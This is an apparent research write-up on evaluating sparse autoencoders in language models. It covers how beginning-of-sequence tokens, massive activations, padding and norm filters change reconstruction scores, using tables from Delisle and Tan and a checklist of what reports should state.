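The factor $\alpha$ brings the two terms to the same size, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. In this kind of training, the choice of spliced positions affects what the SAE learns. If the reconstruction of BOS goes into the model, a bad one raises the KL divergence at many later tokens, so training strongly pushes the SAE to improve it. This pressure is absent when BOS keeps its original activation.

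Karvonen and colleagues mask special tokens in every SAEBench evaluation because some of the SAEs they test were not trained on those tokens. This makes the comparison fairer, since an SAE doesn't lose points for tokens its developers never meant it to handle. But it could hide a failure that users will encounter if they splice the SAE in at every token.

Two SAEs trained with the same library may have been trained on quite different tokens. *Training SAEs*, the guide to the SAELens library, describes a configuration in which the user chooses the model, where to take activations from, the dataset and the number of training tokens. The same caution applies to dictionary_learning, the library that Karvonen and colleagues used for their own SAEs. A write-up therefore has to give the training settings, and preferably the code version.

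### The case for leaving tokens out

When a text begins with BOS, the activation there is always the same, so it carries no information about the text and a single stored vector would reproduce it perfectly. Training an SAE on millions of copies of it seems wasteful.

It may also do harm, because squared error grows with the square of the norm. Lieberum and colleagues scale each layer's activations to an average squared length of 1 so that they can use the same sparsity penalty at every layer. Suppose they had included BOS, with a norm 100 times the usual, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. If ordinary activations have length 1, the average squared length is

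$$\frac{1{,}023 \times 1 + 100^2}{1{,}024} \approx 10.8$$

Dividing by this average would shrink the squared length of ordinary activations to about 0.09. The same penalty would then be nearly 11 times as strict for them, because one token in a thousand had set the scale. *Qwen-Scope* gives a similar reason for filtering out extreme norms, which is to stabilize training.

A first token can also affect how an SAE represents other tokens. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on every position in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and in each of the SAEs they inspected, the third most frequently active direction was one for the first position. It was active on about 30% of tokens, although only one token in 64 is a first token, so about 95% of its activations occurred elsewhere. Those activations were much weaker and had no obvious meaning. They think this is interference from other tokens' activation vectors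 that happen to point slightly in the first token's direction.

This direction always seemed to have a partner pointing almost exactly opposite, which they conjecture cancels the spurious activations. If so, the SAE may use two of its few active directions to represent a token that isn't there. Nobody seems to have tested whether training without the first token removes the pair.

### The case against

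The model relies on the first token even if the token carries no information about the text. Leaving it out of training makes the SAE's task somewhat easier, but splicing the SAE in at every position then gives the later layers a first-token reconstruction that the SAE was never trained to produce.

Keeping the original activation at BOS avoids this. It also barely reduces what the SAE has to explain, because a constant vector can't carry information about the text past the SAE. The argument is weaker when the first token is an ordinary word, because its original activation contains some information about that word, which later layers can then read without going through the SAE. It is weaker still for massive activations later in a text, since those tokens have attended to everything before them. Exempting them could make the SAE look better than it is.

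Scaling each activation separately, as Gao and colleagues do, reduces the problem without excluding any tokens, and so does PC1 bypass.

It seems reasonable to leave a constant BOS token out of training if the splice also keeps its original activation. Leaving it out of training but replacing its activation anyway combines the disadvantages of both approaches. An evaluation meant to predict what happens when users splice the SAE in at every position should also replace every position, including BOS, whatever the SAE was trained on.

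### Whether dropping the first token is enough

All this assumes that the evaluator knows where the massive activations are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a simple check. Delisle and Tan computed PC1's share of the variance on Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, then dropped some tokens, refitted PC1, and computed its share again. A large fall means the dropped tokens were responsible for most of PC1's dominance.

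| Model | BOS added | All tokens | Without the first position | Without the first position or special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | No | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | No | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
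| Gemma-2-2B | No | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position works in GPT-2 and in Llama with BOS, but not in Qwen, and it does little in the Pythia models.

The percentages for Pythia-1.4B make the first token look less important than it is. Excluding the first position halves the ratio of PC1 variance to all other variance, from 22 to 11, as it would if each passage had two equally extreme tokens and the first were one of them. This agrees with the norm filter in the previous section, which found that extreme tokens make up 2.9% of Pythia-1.4B's tokens, or about two per passage. An evaluator who drops only the first token therefore leaves about one extreme token per passage, which is enough to keep PC1 at 92% of the variance.

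The result for Gemma seems to show that other special tokens matter besides the first. I̶t̶ is more likely to come from padding.

Delisle and Tan dropped the token at index zero in each passage's array. If the tokenizer pads short passages on the left, as Gemma's does by default, that token is padding and BOS comes later.

Their token counts closely fit this explanation. With a limit of 512 tokens, adding BOS to the 128 passages raises the total by 128 tokens, so the limit truncates none of them. Every passage would then have padding at index zero. Dropping that position should change nothing, and PC1's share is 70.79% both before and after. With a limit of 128 tokens, adding BOS raises the total by only 78, so about 50 passages must already fill the limit. Only those would have BOS at index zero, so dropping that position would leave 78 of the 128 BOS tokens, or 61%. The ratio of PC1 variance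 to other variance falls from 3.26 to 2.01, which is 62% of its earlier value.

The special token that matters in Gemma is therefore probably BOS. An evaluator who wants to drop BOS should find it by its vocabulary ID, because its index in the array may not be zero.

### When masking special tokens is not enough

Masking special tokens fails to exclude the first token in a different set of models. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen-2.5 don't add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token by default, so the first token is usually an ordinary word and the mask doesn't cover it. In GPT-2, that one token per passage accounts for nearly all of the first principal component's dominance.

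Some released suites show the same limitation. Delisle and Tan tested Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope SAEs without start, end and padding tokens, and compared content FVU, which ignores PC1, with total FVU. Their ratio $R$ gives a lower limit on PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$. Error outside PC1 can't exceed the total error, so $R$ is at most $1/(1-w_1)$, and

$$w_1 \geq 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

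At layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, the ratio is about 2.2, so PC1 still has at least 54% of the variance after the exclusion. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the ratio is 1.56, so PC1 has at least 36%. In Llama-3.1-8B the ratio never exceeds 1.06, so total FVU is a fair summary there. The ratio can't show whether PC1's remaining share of the variance in the Gemma models comes from a few massive activations or from variation across many ordinary tokens.

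### What adding BOS changes

PC1 still dominates in Llama-3.1-8B when the text doesn't begin with BOS, which implies that some later tokens then have massive activations that they wouldn't have with BOS.

In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, PC1 explains only 9% of the variance without BOS, even with the first word included. Gemma's massive activations seem to depend on BOS itself, whereas in Llama an ordinary word at the start can produce them instead.

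*Llama Scope* added BOS to the start of every document but excluded its activation from training, so its SAEs probably trained on very few massive activations. If a user runs Llama without BOS, ordinary words can have massive activations that the SAEs never learned to reconstruct, and a mask for special tokens won't exclude them. Running Gemma without BOS avoids the massive activations but puts the model in a state that its SAEs weren't trained on.

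### How far a norm filter moves the score

A norm filter drops tokens whose activation norm exceeds a cutoff, so the evaluator doesn't need to know where they are. Because the Qwen team didn't give the cutoff of its training filter, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on the Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B. The results below are for SAEs with 50 active directions and a cutoff of 10 times the median, which removes about 0.8% of tokens. In their 128-token contexts, that is about one token per context, presumably the first in most cases.

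| Layer | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 178 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

At layer 7, the filter changes the SAE's score from worse than a constant guess to 76% of the variance explained. At layer 30, the same filter makes the total FVU almost four times worse. Both columns use the same SAEs and the same reconstructions of the other 99.2% of tokens.

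The score moves in different directions because the SAEs differ in how well they reconstruct the extreme tokens. At layer 7, PC1 has 99.71% of the variance, so the error outside it contributes about $178 \times 0.0029 \approx 0.52$ to the total FVU of 1.02. The remaining 0.50 is error along PC1, so the SAE misses about half of the variance in that direction. The same calculation gives an FVU along PC1 of about 4% at layer 18 and close to zero at layer 30. Extreme tokens that the SAE reconstructs well add a lot of variance and little error, so removing them raises the total FVU.

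The filter, which removes one token per context, can also change which of two SAEs looks better. At layer 7, the SAE with 100 active directions has a total FVU of 1.10 on all tokens, worse than the 1.02 of the SAE with 50. With the filter applied, it has 0.21, better than the other's 0.24.

At layers 7 and 18, all three cutoffs give the same result, because no activation has a norm between 5 and 20 times the median. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removes almost no activations and gives a total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.07, compared with 0.28 for a cutoff of 10. The unstated cutoff could therefore change the reported score by a factor of four at this layer.

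These are reconstruction scores, and Delisle and Tan did not splice the Qwen-Scope SAEs into the model. The layer 7 result is still a reason for caution, because in their own experiments the loss rose most in the two models where the SAE failed to reconstruct the massive part. Before splicing the layer 7 SAE in at every token, it would be worth comparing the loss with and without the original activations at the extreme tokens.

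### What a report needs to state

A reader can compare two loss increases only if the evaluators measured them on the same terms. A report should state:

- which tokens the developers left out of SAE training;
- which positions kept their original activations during the splice;
- which predictions count toward the average;
- whether each context begins with BOS, how long the contexts are, and whether they are packed or padded;
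- for a norm filter, the cutoff, the layer, the share of tokens removed and how the evaluator computed the norm.

Filters that remove tokens by activation norm don't all compute the norm the same way. Delisle and Tan measured each activation's distance from the mean when they filtered their own training data, but used the raw norm for the Qwen-Scope SAEs. A cutoff at the same multiple of the median could remove different tokens under the two definitions.

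"Leaving out end-of-sequence tokens" is ambiguous too, because each prediction involves two tokens. It could mean dropping the prediction whose target is the end-of-sequence token, which tests whether the model can predict where a text ends. It could also mean dropping the prediction made at that token, which in packed text is a guess at the first word of an unrelated document. An evaluation can avoid the ambiguity by stating the positions at which the dropped predictions are made.

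An evaluator can describe most of the token handling in one sentence, such as "We added BOS to each 1,024-token context, kept its original activation, replaced all others, and averaged the loss over predictions made from the second position onward." If the evaluator also reports the loss increase with BOS replaced, readers can see how much smaller the increase is when BOS keeps its original activation.
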